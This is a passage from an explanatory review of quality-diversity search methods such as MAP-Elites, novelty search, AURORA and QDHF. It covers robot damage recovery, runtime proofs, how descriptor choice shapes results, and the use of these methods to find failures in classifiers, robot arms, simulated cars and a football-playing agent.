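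When the real robot slows down because of damage, it starts with the fastest gait in the archive and measures its actual speed. It then corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. After one trial of gait $\chi$, the predicted speed of any gait $x$ becomes

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + \frac{k(x,\chi)}{1+\sigma^2}\,\big(p - P(\chi)\big),$$

where $P$ is the speed in the simulation, $p$ is the speed just measured and $\sigma^2$ is a small allowance for measurement noise. The similarity $k$ is 1 for the tested gait itself and falls toward 0 with distance in behavior space. If the archive promised 0.30 meters per second and the damaged robot manages 0.10, the prediction for that gait falls by about 0.20. The prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.5 falls by about 0.10.

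The robot next tries the gait with the highest total of corrected predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty about that speed. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits that rely on a broken leg. The robot stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues built eight archives independently and used each five times per condition. For comparison, they also ran a standard hand-designed gait.

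| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait chosen from the archive (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find its new gait. It needed no more than 134 seconds 95% of the time.

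Many of the fastest gaits in the archive stopped working when the robot was missing a leg. Some that stayed fast came from cells in which that leg had rarely touched the ground, and a search for speed alone might have discarded them. When Cully and colleagues used the same kind of trial-and-error method to search the 36 control numbers directly, without an archive, it found no working gaits. But that comparison removes the stored gaits, their predicted speeds and the six-number description together, so it doesn't show how much the archive's variety contributed by itself.

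A second experiment showed where such an archive fails. An arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after one of 14 kinds of damage, using archives of more than 11,000 arm positions. It reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because the archives lacked the movements that would have compensated for the damage. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which recorded only the gripper's final position.

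### Dividing larger spaces and proposing better candidates

A grid grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With five intervals per dimension, it has 15,625 cells in six dimensions and nearly ten million in ten. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (2016) introduces a version where the user sets the number of cells directly. Before the search begins, the algorithm spreads that many points, called centroids, evenly through the behavior space. Each candidate then belongs to the cell of the nearest centroid, and the rest of MAP-Elites stays the same. A thousand cells in ten dimensions are manageable, but each covers a large region, so more candidates count as duplicates.

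Another extension changes how the search produces candidates. Ordinary MAP-Elites mutates elites at random and doesn't adjust its mutations based on which ones succeeded. CMA-ME, the method of *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019), combines its archive with CMA-ES, an established optimizer for candidates made up of numbers. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by fitness, and moves and stretches the distribution toward the best ones. CMA-ME can instead rank candidates that fill empty cells first, followed by those that improve most on an existing elite.

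If the gaits that entered the archive mostly had both a longer stride and a higher step than the rest of their batch, the next batch will tend to increase both together. If a batch adds nothing to the archive, the search restarts from a randomly chosen elite. Because the distribution is defined over numbers, the method doesn't apply directly to the wording of a prompt.

### What runtime theory proves

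The experiments leave open whether keeping variety helps a search find better candidates in general. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) prove in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* that it does on certain problems. They compare MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm whose maximum population size equals the number of cells in the archive. Both start with the same number of random candidates and use the same mutations. In MAP-Elites, a new candidate has to beat the elite in its own cell, while in the ordinary algorithm it has to beat the worst member of the whole population.

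One of their problems is to choose at most $k$ of $n$ items to maximize the set's value. Adding an item never lowers the value, but the gain shrinks as the set grows. For example, a new sensor adds less when others already cover the same area. A candidate is a string of $n$ zeros and ones that marks the chosen items, and mutation flips each digit with probability $1/n$. The descriptor is the number of items chosen, so the archive keeps the best set found for each size.

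In the proof, MAP-Elites first reaches the empty set by removing items one at a time. For any set, there is some item whose addition closes at least $1/k$ of the gap between the set's value and the best possible value. Adding that item produces a set in the next cell, where it becomes the elite unless the current one is at least as good. After $k$ such steps, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap remains, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

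MAP-Elites therefore finds a set with at least 63% of the optimal value, which is the best guarantee possible in polynomial time. At each step, it must pick the right elite, which has a probability of at least $1/(n+1)$, and flip only the right digit, which has a probability of at least $1/(en)$. Each step so takes at most $en(n+1)$ evaluations on average, and the expected total number of evaluations grows no faster than $n^2(\log n + k)$.

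Qian and colleagues construct a case in which the ordinary algorithm's expected time to get much beyond half of the optimum grows exponentially with $n$. The case has two groups of points, one nearly twice as large as the other, and a line joins every point in one group to every point in the other. The task is to choose as many points as the smaller group contains, so that they touch as many lines as possible. Choosing the whole smaller group touches every line, while choosing the same number of points from the larger group touches only about half, and exchanging a few of those for points from the smaller group makes the result worse. If the whole population consists of sets from the larger group, the algorithm can escape only through a single mutation that changes a fixed fraction of the digits.

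This result concerns the average running time, so it doesn't show that the ordinary algorithm often fails on this problem. The proof relies on an unlucky start that is exponentially unlikely but takes so long to escape that it still dominates the average. In the same way, if one run in a million takes a trillion steps, it adds a million steps to the mean.

The guarantee for MAP-Elites also depends on a descriptor that fits the problem. Here the descriptor is the number of items chosen, so MAP-Elites can build a good solution by adding one item at a time. A greedy algorithm, which adds the best item at each step, builds its solution the same way and has the same guarantee. Qian and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for set cover, where the task is to cover $m$ elements with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight, and the descriptor is the number of elements covered.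 In expected polynomial time, MAP-Elites finds a solution whose total weight is at most $\ln m + 1$ times the minimum.

These theorems concern only the best candidate. For someone collecting failures, the time needed to fill the archive matters more. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied both that time and the time needed to find the best candidate for every cell. They proved an upper bound on the expected time to fill all cells when candidates are strings of zeros and ones and the descriptor is the number of ones. In that setting, every cell can be filled, and changing one digit moves a candidate to a neighboring cell. Neither condition is certain to hold for a grid of attack styles and risk categories.

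## How does the choice of descriptor decide what a search finds?

Novelty search and MAP-Elites reward a candidate only for differences that the descriptor records. Two candidates with the same descriptor may differ in other ways, but neither algorithm selects for those differences or reserves a place for them.

Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, compare two ways of sorting the gaits of a six-legged robot. Sorting by how long each leg touches the ground, with speed as the fitness, produces the many fast gaits that Cully and colleagues used for damage recovery. Sorting by the robot's final position, with fitness based on its orientation, produces ways of walking in many directions, which are useful for navigation.

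### Two errors on a four-cell grid

Suppose a tester searches for faults in a shop's chatbot and sorts the conversations by language (English or Spanish) and length (short or long), which gives four cells. The chatbot has six faults, three that appear only in long English conversations and three that appear only in long Spanish ones. MAP-Elites keeps only the worst conversation in each cell, so the archive never holds more than two of the six faults. Searching for longer can only replace one fault with another. Lehman and Stanley use the term conflation for when a search treats different behaviors as the same because their descriptors match.

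The opposite error is to count one fault several times. Suppose another chatbot's only fault is that it gets delivery dates wrong, in both languages and in conversations of any length. This fault can fill all four cells.

The second result scores higher on the usual measures, coverage and QD-score. If the two elites from the first chatbot have fitness 0.9 and 0.8, coverage is 50% and the QD-score is 1.7. If the date fault has fitness 0.6 in every cell, coverage is 100% and the QD-score is 2.4. Both measures are calculated from the same cells that caused the mistake, so neither can be used to detect it.

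A finer grid alone doesn't solve the problem. With ten intervals for length instead of two, the six faults might land in separate cells if they happen to occur at different lengths, but the date fault could then fill 20 cells.

### When does conflation stop a search?

Lehman and Stanley changed the descriptor in their hard maze to test how much conflation matters. Their original descriptor was the robot's final position, and with it novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 evaluations on average.

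Lehman and Stanley first reduced conflation by recording the robot's position at up to 200 equally spaced moments, which gives a descriptor of up to 400 numbers. Two robots that reach the same corner by different routes then count as different. The search still found the goal consistently, with no significant loss of performance, even though this descriptor counts many more ways of wandering as new. They credit NEAT's simple starting networks, since chaotic wandering usually takes a complex network, but fixed-size networks did about as well in tests by Gomes and colleagues.

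A simpler explanation may be that the 400 numbers are far from independent. A robot can't be in one corner at one moment and in the opposite corner at the next, so its path can vary in far fewer than 400 independent ways. If that is right, the result doesn't contradict the warning by Salehi and colleagues that distances lose their meaning in long descriptors. Expecting the same success from 400 unrelated features would still be risky.

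Lehman and Stanley then increased conflation by laying a grid over the maze and using the center of the robot's final square as its descriptor, so that all robots ending in the same square counted as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two-by-two up to about 17 million squares on each side, with 40 runs each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The four-by-four grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviors, was the slowest, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as the original descriptor. Even so, only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations and had to start again.

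The coarse grids worked because they merged only neighboring positions. Novelty gave no guidance inside a square that the search had already reached. But when a robot happened to enter the next square, it scored higher than the others, and the search continued from there.

In the last test, the descriptor was the fitness itself, a measure of how far from the goal the robot ended up. Novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That was better than selecting for fitness directly, which succeeded in three or four (the paper gives both figures), but far worse than with any of the grids.

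If the descriptor is distance to the goal, all positions on a circle around the goal have the same descriptor. Suppose many robots have ended up in a dead end 40 units from the goal. A later robot that also stops 40 units away, but in the corridor that leads to the goal, has the same descriptor as they do. Novelty search gives it a low score and probably discards it, even though it was the stepping stone to a solution.

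Lehman and Stanley conclude that conflation does harm when it hides stepping stones, and that the amount of conflation matters less. In their results, the four-by-four grid did much better than distance to the goal, even though the grid can take only 16 values and distance can take thousands. They add that conflation can even help when it merges behaviors that differ in ways irrelevant to the goal, because the search then doesn't spend effort exploring those differences.

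This is reassuring only when the aim is to reach a goal. These runs measured whether a robot solved the maze, so a descriptor that treats different behaviors as the same does no harm if the search still succeeds. A search for varied failures aims to find those differences. Even if a four-by-four grid reliably leads to the exit, MAP-Elites ends up with at most 16 robots.

### Descriptors that fit the goal and descriptors that don't

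In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley call a descriptor aligned with quality if searching for new behavior also tends to raise fitness. They expect alignment when each behavior has a narrow range of fitness and the best fitness changes little between neighboring behaviors. A robot's final position in a closed maze is an aligned descriptor, and it meets both conditions fairly well because it determines the robot's distance from the goal.

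The variety people want is often not aligned with quality. An engineer may want walking creatures with different numbers of legs, but adding legs doesn't by itself make a creature walk better. Pugh and colleagues therefore asked whether a search using an unaligned descriptor can still find good candidates on hard problems.

The experiments used three mazes, each with several routes to the goal. In the small maze, a robot first had to escape one trap around the starting point. The other two, called gauntlets, each had strict time limits and four chains of smaller mazes leading to the goal. The routes in one gauntlet varied in difficulty, while those in the other were all hard and roughly mirror images of each other. Fitness was the straight-line distance to the goal, so dead ends could mislead any search that used it.

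Pugh and colleagues wanted to collect robots that faced in different directions along the way. They divided each trial into five parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. This gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells, and in the ideal archive every cell would hold a robot that came as close to the goal as its sequence of directions allowed. The descriptor is unaligned because a robot can produce any of these sequences without reaching the goal.

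Pugh and colleagues compared 15 versions of search and ran each 20 times per maze, for 900 runs. One version selected by fitness alone. Ten versions came from running five algorithms with either the direction descriptor or the final position. The five algorithms were novelty search, novelty search with local competition, MAP-Elites and two variants of MAP-Elites. The remaining four versions combined both descriptors. To compare the versions, they sorted the robots from each run by direction and calculated the QD-score from the real driving distance to the goal, which none of the searches could use.

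In the small maze, several searches came close to the highest possible score of 1,024,000, including novelty search with local competition on the direction descriptor alone. MAP-Elites on that descriptor usually scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three of its 20 runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. These three runs scored low even though they had filled every cell, because many of their elites were robots that had spent the whole trial driving around inside the trap, facing whichever way their cell required.

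The problem was worse in the harder mazes. In both gauntlets, every search that used only the direction descriptor was worse at finding routes to the goal than selection by fitness alone. In the symmetric gauntlet, four of these five algorithms never found a complete route, and the fifth found two in its 20 runs. All searches that included the final position did better than fitness alone. Searching by final position even produced a higher QD-score there than searching by direction, although the score measures variety in direction. Robots that got farther through the maze also faced different ways, although the search didn't reward them for it.

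Pugh and colleagues suggest using both descriptors at once rather than relying on this coincidence. Their best combination gave each robot three scores: its novelty in final position, its novelty in direction, and how well it did compared with robots with similar directions. NSGA-II then selected robots using all three scores. This combination was among the best on QD-score in all three mazes. It clearly led in the asymmetric gauntlet, but in the symmetric one its score didn't differ significantly from that of novelty search with local competition on the final position.

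The two descriptors seem to help at different stages. In the symmetric gauntlet, searches that used only direction improved quickly and then stalled at a low score, because they could fill the easy cells but couldn't get past the traps. Searches that used only the final position improved slowly but ended much higher. Searches that used both improved quickly and also ended high.

The version of MAP-Elites with two descriptors keeps one grid for final positions and another for directions. It draws equal numbers of parents from each grid and tries to place every new robot in both. Suppose a robot is the first to escape from a trap, but its direction cell already holds a fitter robot that is stuck in a dead end near the goal. The direction grid rejects the new robot, but the position grid keeps it because its cell there is empty. Its descendants may later improve many of the direction cells.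 Combining the two descriptors in one grid would also save this robot, but that grid would have about a million cells, compared with about 1,000 in each of the two separate grids.

In the symmetric gauntlet, searches that combined both descriptors found significantly fewer of the routes than the two best searches that used final position alone, because they also spent effort on directions. Pugh and colleagues made many comparisons without tightening their significance threshold, so the smaller differences are less certain than the broad pattern.

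To test for alignment, they suggest running plain novelty search with the proposed descriptor and checking whether it beats selection by fitness. A tester of AI systems could do the same with a descriptor for failures. If new descriptor values turn up easily among harmless inputs, as new directions did inside the trap, a full grid is weak evidence of how many failures the system has.

### Learning the descriptor from observations

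Since a badly chosen descriptor can spoil a search, several researchers have tried to have the search learn one. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, object to hand-written descriptors on two grounds. The designer needs to know the task well to choose one, and the choice limits what the search will collect. Their algorithm, AURORA, works as follows:

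1. Run each candidate and record raw data about it, such as a picture from a camera above the robot.
2. Compress the data into a few numbers with a neural network called an encoder, and use these numbers as the descriptor.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its descriptor is far enough from those already there, or if it improves on a similar candidate.
4. From time to time, train the encoder again on the data from all candidates in the archive, and recalculate their descriptors.

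The encoder learns together with a second network, which rebuilds the original data from the compressed numbers. The smaller the error in the rebuilt data, the better the encoding. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three color channels contains 12,288 values, but the default descriptor has only ten, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the picture.

Because the learned numbers have no fixed scale, AURORA can't rely on a fixed grid or a fixed distance for entry. It adjusts the required distance $d_{\min}$ to keep the archive near a target size $N$:

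$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min}\,\big(1 + K(|C| - N)\big),$$

where $|C|$ is the current number of candidates and $K$ is a small constant. If the archive grows too large, the required distance rises and fewer candidates qualify.

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged robot, and a robotic arm that pushed a puck across a table. The raw data were an overhead picture for the first two robots and the puck's path for the arm. Over 20 runs per task, AURORA reached nearly as many final positions as a similar search that used the final position of the robot or puck directly, even without being given final position as its descriptor. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also reports that AURORA performed only very slightly worse than MAP-Elites with a hand-written descriptor.

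AURORA also found differences in behavior that can't be seen from the final position. In some runs, the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back. The puck reached the same place along more varied paths, because the raw data contained the whole path. The tradeoff was that, for a given final position of the puck, the best candidates had lower fitness than those from the hand-written descriptor.

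The encoder can also make both errors from the four-cell example. When Grillotti and Cully cut the descriptor for the six-legged robot from ten numbers to two, the search found fewer of the robot's possible orientations, a sign that the encoder was merging them. In the maze, the two-number encoder placed some robots far apart even though they had stopped at nearly the same spot. An encoder trained from scratch on the same final archive produced a more orderly map, so the disorder came from training the encoder step by step while the search was still exploring, not from the pictures.

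### Learning the descriptor from people

A difference that matters for reconstructing an image may not matter to the person using the archive. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, therefore train the descriptor on judgments of similarity. In their method, QDHF, a judge sees three candidates and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first.

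QDHF calculates the descriptor $z$ as a set of weighted sums of a candidate's features, and training adjusts the weights. If the judge says that candidate 1 is more like candidate 2 than candidate 3, training reduces the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between two descriptors and $m$ is a chosen margin. Suppose $m = 0.5$, candidate 2 is at a distance of 1.0 from candidate 1, and candidate 3 is at 1.2. The order is already right, but the loss is still 0.3, because candidate 3 should be at least 0.5 farther away than candidate 2. Training shifts the weights until it is.

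MAP-Elites then uses the learned descriptor. The first judgments are about random, mostly poor candidates, so QDHF collects new judgments about better candidates during the search and updates the weights four times in all. A simpler version learns the weights only once, before the search.

Ding and colleagues compared these methods on a ten-joint arm and on a robot in a maze. The true descriptor was the final position of the arm's tip or of the robot. The table gives the percentage of true positions covered, first by all candidates a search ever found and then by those left in its final archive. Both versions of AURORA in the table retrained their encoder during the search.

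| Source of the descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, neural network | 63.2 | 18.9 | 46.7 | 22.8 |
| AURORA, weighted sums | 59.0 | 19.0 | 45.3 | 21.0 |
| QDHF, learned once | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| QDHF, updated | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| True position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

Ding and colleagues say that QDHF closely matches search with the true descriptor. That is right for the positions found but not for those kept. In the maze, the final archive had lost nearly half of the positions that the search had reached, because the learned descriptor merged robots that the true one would have separated. Anyone who keeps only the archive never learns about them. (Saving every candidate and sorting them again later would help, but requires knowing the right descriptor by then.)

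In these two tasks, a program rather than a person answered each question by comparing the true positions, so the judgments came from the same descriptor that the method was supposed to replace. The experiment therefore shows that QDHF can recover a descriptor from comparisons if the judge uses one consistently. It can also tolerate some mistakes. Reversing 5% of the answers in the arm task made no significant difference, and QDHF still did better than AURORA with 20% reversed.

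For the third task, which used human data, Ding and colleagues searched for varied pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They took their judgments from DreamSim, a model trained on people's opinions about which images look alike. The average distance between pictures was 0.517 with QDHF and 0.405 when they kept the generated pictures that best matched the prompt. But DreamSim also measured these distances, so the result is partly circular. A survey of human viewers gives better evidence, with 66.7% of responses calling the QDHF pictures more varied and 24.8% choosing the others. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which combines MAP-Elites with another method for learning descriptors from feedback, likewise found that such descriptors fit human requirements much better than those learned from data alone.

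### Does learning remove the choice?

The designer doesn't have to write a learned descriptor by hand, but several decisions still determine what it records. The first is which data to collect. AURORA could find varied paths for the puck because Grillotti and Cully had recorded the whole path. If they had recorded only the final position, the encoder could not have recovered the rest of the path.

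The features in QDHF's arm task contained even more of the answer. The position of the arm's tip is a weighted sum of the sines and cosines of its accumulated joint angles. Ding and colleagues used these sines and cosines as the input, so training only had to find the weights. In the maze task, the input was the robot's position at every step, including the last. These are sensible choices, but a designer can make them only after deciding that position is what matters.

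The choice of training loss also affects what a search finds, and the arm task isolates this effect rather well. AURORA's second version and QDHF both calculated weighted sums of the same input. AURORA's weights were chosen to preserve as much of the overall variation as possible, and its archive covered 19% of the true positions. QDHF's were chosen to agree with the judge, and its archive covered 60%. For the same reason, an encoder trained to reconstruct images will tend to preserve whatever changes many pixels. It might leave out a small warning light, even if the light were the only sign of a dangerous fault.

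In their later paper, Grillotti and Cully note that AURORA fills much of its archive with behaviors that are useless for the task at hand. They therefore let a task guide the archive. A program tries to solve the task with the stored candidates and marks the ones it used. The algorithm then multiplies a new candidate's distances to the rest of the archive by its relevance, which is 1 divided by its average distance to the nearest marked candidates. For example, take an entry threshold of 1 and two new candidates that are each at a distance of 1 from their nearest neighbor in the archive. A candidate with an average distance of 0.5 to the nearest marked candidates has its distance of 1 counted as 2 and gets in, while one with an average distance of 2 has it counted as 0.5 and is rejected. The designer no longer writes the descriptor but has to choose the task.

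When a descriptor is learned from human feedback, it depends on who the judges are and what question they answer. In the arm task, the program that acted as judge compared only the positions of the tip, so two different postures with the same tip position counted as identical. The same kind of conflation had left the damaged arm of Cully and colleagues without the movements it needed. Similarly, one judge of chatbot failures might call two failures alike because both concern refunds, and another might call them alike because the chatbot forgot an earlier message in both. Training on each judge's answers would produce different archives from the same failures.

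The three English faults in the four-cell example would fall into separate cells only if the recorded data differed between them and the training loss gave that difference enough weight. If the tester records only the conversations, and two faults inside the model produce the same wrong answer to the same kind of question, training on those conversations cannot separate the two faults.

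## What failures have these methods found in robots, vehicles and other trained systems?

To prepare their walking robot for damage, Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites with gaits as candidates and speed as fitness. In a search for failures, the system under test stays fixed, each candidate is a situation to put it in, and fitness measures how badly it performs. MAP-Elites needs no other change. For example, a driving test could group roads by their number of bends and keep, from each group, the road on which the car strays farthest from its lane.

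High fitness is harder to interpret here, however. A car may leave its lane because the driving system is poor or because no car could take the bend. Even if a better system would have stayed in the lane, the failure matters less if nobody would build such a road. A search that rewards only failure can produce situations that don't occur in use, so a tester has to check whether each scenario in the archive is realistic and whether the system could have succeeded in it.

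### Pictures of nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) applied MAP-Elites to image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The main classifier tested was trained on 1.3 million photographs to recognize 1,000 classes, such as starfish and baseball. The archive had one cell per class, and fitness was the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to that class. The algorithm compared each new image with the current elite in all 1,000 cells and replaced the elite wherever the new image had higher fitness.

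The researchers hoped for recognizable pictures, but the search mostly produced abstract patterns. In one version, mutation changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence was only 22%, though for 45 classes it gave at least 99% confidence that an image resembling television static showed the object. In the other version, mutation changed a small network that calculated each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. Some patterns had a distinctive feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but people would not have named the object unprompted.

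MAP-Elites mainly saved computing time in this experiment, since evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results. Adjusting the pixels directly to raise the network's confidence also produced mostly unrecognizable images that fooled it, but they were of a different kind from the evolved ones. Separate runs of MAP-Elites found quite different images for the same class. The network therefore had several weaknesses per class, and each archive could keep only one of them.

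The classifier could have done better on these images by giving every class a low confidence. It is less clear that such images would come up in practice, since nobody photographs these patterns by accident. Nguyen and colleagues argue that somebody might present one on purpose, for example to a security camera that recognizes faces. An attacker without access to the exact network would have a harder time. When Nguyen and colleagues showed the images to a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, it gave 64% of them the same label as the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6%.

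Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair the classifiers by adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. This lowered the photograph classifier's median confidence in a new search from 88% to 12%, but 15 rounds of it made no difference for a classifier of handwritten digits. The repaired photograph classifier had partly learned to recognize the generator's style. When shown 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of pattern-making network, it put 45 of them in the extra class.

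### A robot arm that stops at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested software for shared control of a robot arm. The user steers the arm toward a bottle with a joystick, while the software predicts which bottle the user wants and helps move the arm there. Each scenario specified the bottles' positions and five sideways errors in a simulated user's path. Fitness was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of ten seconds.

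They wanted to know how much user error the software could tolerate, so their descriptor consisted of the distance between the bottles and the total size of the user's errors. They did not look for the single worst scenario, such as a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, because it is easy to find and unlikely to happen. This approach partly answers the realism objection, since the archive shows how unusual each failure is. A timeout in a cell for nearly perfect users is more worrying than one caused by wild steering, and needs an explanation.

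With two bottles and 10,000 simulated scenarios per run, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells on average. Random sampling filled 48%, and the optimizer CMA-ES, which searched only for scenarios that took a long time, filled 39%. Another test replaced the size of the errors in the descriptor with an estimate of how rationally the user was steering. Random sampling then filled 22%, while MAP-Elites again filled 63%. A single large error is enough to make a user look irrational, so nearly all randomly generated users ended up at that end of the grid.

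Some failures were predictable, such as a robot arm going to the wrong bottle because the user steered badly. Surprisingly, the arm also failed when the user steered almost perfectly. If one bottle stood close behind the other and the user wanted the one at the back, the arm stopped at the front one and stayed there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the program's cost function, which dropped near any bottle, so the software treated the nearest one as almost certainly the goal. The simulated user also pushed more gently near each point on the planned path, so the software's own motion could cancel the push. When they removed the drop, the arm reached the right bottle, which showed that the task was possible. A real user could also have freed the arm by pushing harder, but would have had to work against the robot's motion.

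Fontaine and Nikolaidis then reproduced some of the scenarios on a physical arm with real joystick input. This shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often they would. They leave the realism of the simulated users and tables as an open problem, and suggest placing objects as in the failure scenarios to see whether ordinary participants have the same trouble.

The descriptor didn't record whether the bottles stood in line. The search probably found this arrangement because it had to fill the cells for accurate users, where bad steering couldn't cause a timeout. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), Nikolaidis adds the cause of failure to the descriptor by recording the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong goal. This separates failures caused by a wrong guess from the rest. In one failure of the other kind,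 the robot guessed correctly, but the arrangement of the objects drove the arm toward its joint limits, and the robot had to replan its motion.

### When is a five still a five?

In both studies the researchers chose the descriptor themselves. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) offers a procedure for choosing one. The team tested a classifier of handwritten digits and a simulated car whose network steered from camera images. People first looked at sample digits and roads, named the features that seemed important, and rated each sample on them. The team then looked for formulas that agreed with the ratings. For digits they kept boldness, rotation and breaks in the line, but dropped smoothness because the raters often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings.

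For the digits, fitness depended on how close the network came to preferring a wrong digit, and for the car, on how close it came to leaving its lane. Each search used two features at a time and ran for one hour on the digits and ten hours on the car. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared their tool, DeepHyperion, under the same time limits with DLFuzz, which changes the pixels of digit images, and DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs where only one causes a failure.

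DeepHyperion filled more than 100 cells with misclassified digits for every pair of features. Depending on the pair, it found between 1,163 and 7,292 of them per run, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. On the car it found between 140 and 213 failures per run, compared with 5 for DeepJanus. These margins somewhat overstate DeepHyperion's advantage, since it was the only tool in the comparison designed to fill the cells, and DeepJanus isn't designed to find a large number of failures.

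The car results also show how a descriptor can inflate the apparent variety. The map with the most failure cells, 53 on average, sorted roads by how far the car drove from the middle of the lane and how much its steering varied. But a car near the edge of its lane is already close to failing, so this map reveals little about which roads cause trouble. A map sorted by the number of turns and the tightest curve would have been more useful to a road tester, but it had no region where failure was consistently likely.

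To keep the inputs plausible, Zohdinasab and colleagues changed the strokes of a digit or the course of a road instead of individual pixels. A road also had to fit inside a square, start and end at different points, and never cross itself. None of these rules ensures that a car could take the tightest bend. All the reported digit searches began with fives, and some of the bold fives that the classifier misread had closed into a loop that could pass for part of a 6 or a 9. If a person would also read such an image as a 6, the classifier hasn't made a mistake.

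Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied invalid inputs with 220 human assessors and five test generators. One of the generators was DeepJanus, which represents digits and roads the same way as DeepHyperion. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the system is meant to choose from. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered image of a dog may look very strange and still be recognizable as a dog. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time.

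A valid input may still have the wrong label. Test generators usually start from an example with a known label and assume that small changes preserve it, but Riccio and Tonella found that this isn't always true. How much realism matters depends on the purpose of the test. Riccio and Tonella regard images with altered pixels as more relevant to security, where an attacker may produce them deliberately, than to ordinary use.

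### Football and regret

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a fitness measure that accounted for whether the system could have done better. They tested TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to control a team in a simulated football game. Each candidate specified starting positions for the ball and 20 players. If fitness had been the number of goals conceded, the search could have put the ball in front of an undefended goal, where any team would concede.

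Their method, MADRID, instead uses regret, the gap between how well the system did and how well the best possible player would have done. Nobody has the best possible player, so MADRID compares TiZero with 51 other policies, or ways of playing: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. For a starting position $\theta$, the estimated regret is

$$V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T),$$

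where $\pi_T$ is TiZero, $\pi_R$ is the other policy, and $V^{\theta}(A,B)$ is the average result of $A$ playing against $B$. A short game counts as 1 if $A$ scores, −1 if $B$ scores, and 0 if neither does.

Suppose an earlier version of TiZero plays the final version four times from the same position, scoring in three games while the fourth is goalless, so its average is 0.75. When the final version plays itself from that position, it scores once in four games and never concedes, so its average is 0.25. The regret is the difference, 0.5. With the ball in front of an undefended goal, both versions would score every time and the regret would be zero. Apart from luck, a positive regret therefore means that better play was possible. Luck does matter, because MADRID averages only four games and MAP-Elites keeps the highest estimate in each cell.

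The descriptor combined the ball's position, divided into 160 areas, with the policy used for comparison, giving 8,160 cells. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with three random seeds for 5,000 iterations, which took about eight and a half days. On randomly chosen positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was generally the better player. An archive filled with random positions matched MADRID at first but then fell behind, because it never used the positions it had already found to generate new ones. In about 90% of MADRID's final positions, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero.

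The researchers watched the highest-scoring games and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot at their own goal, or hesitated in front of the opponent's goal. They also sprinted all the time, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. The descriptor could not have distinguished these mistakes, so offside passes may fill many cells, and two different mistakes with the ball in the same area compete for one cell.

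The search placed players at random and then shifted them at random, so some of its positions might never arise in a match, and regret doesn't measure how realistic a position is. This matters less for the weakness against slow opponents, since any opponent could exploit it by slowing down. Samvelyan and colleagues left fixing the weaknesses to later work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the approach as adaptable to other domains, but it needs other policies that sometimes outperform the target, and those may not exist for a new kind of robot.

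### Robots that follow written instructions

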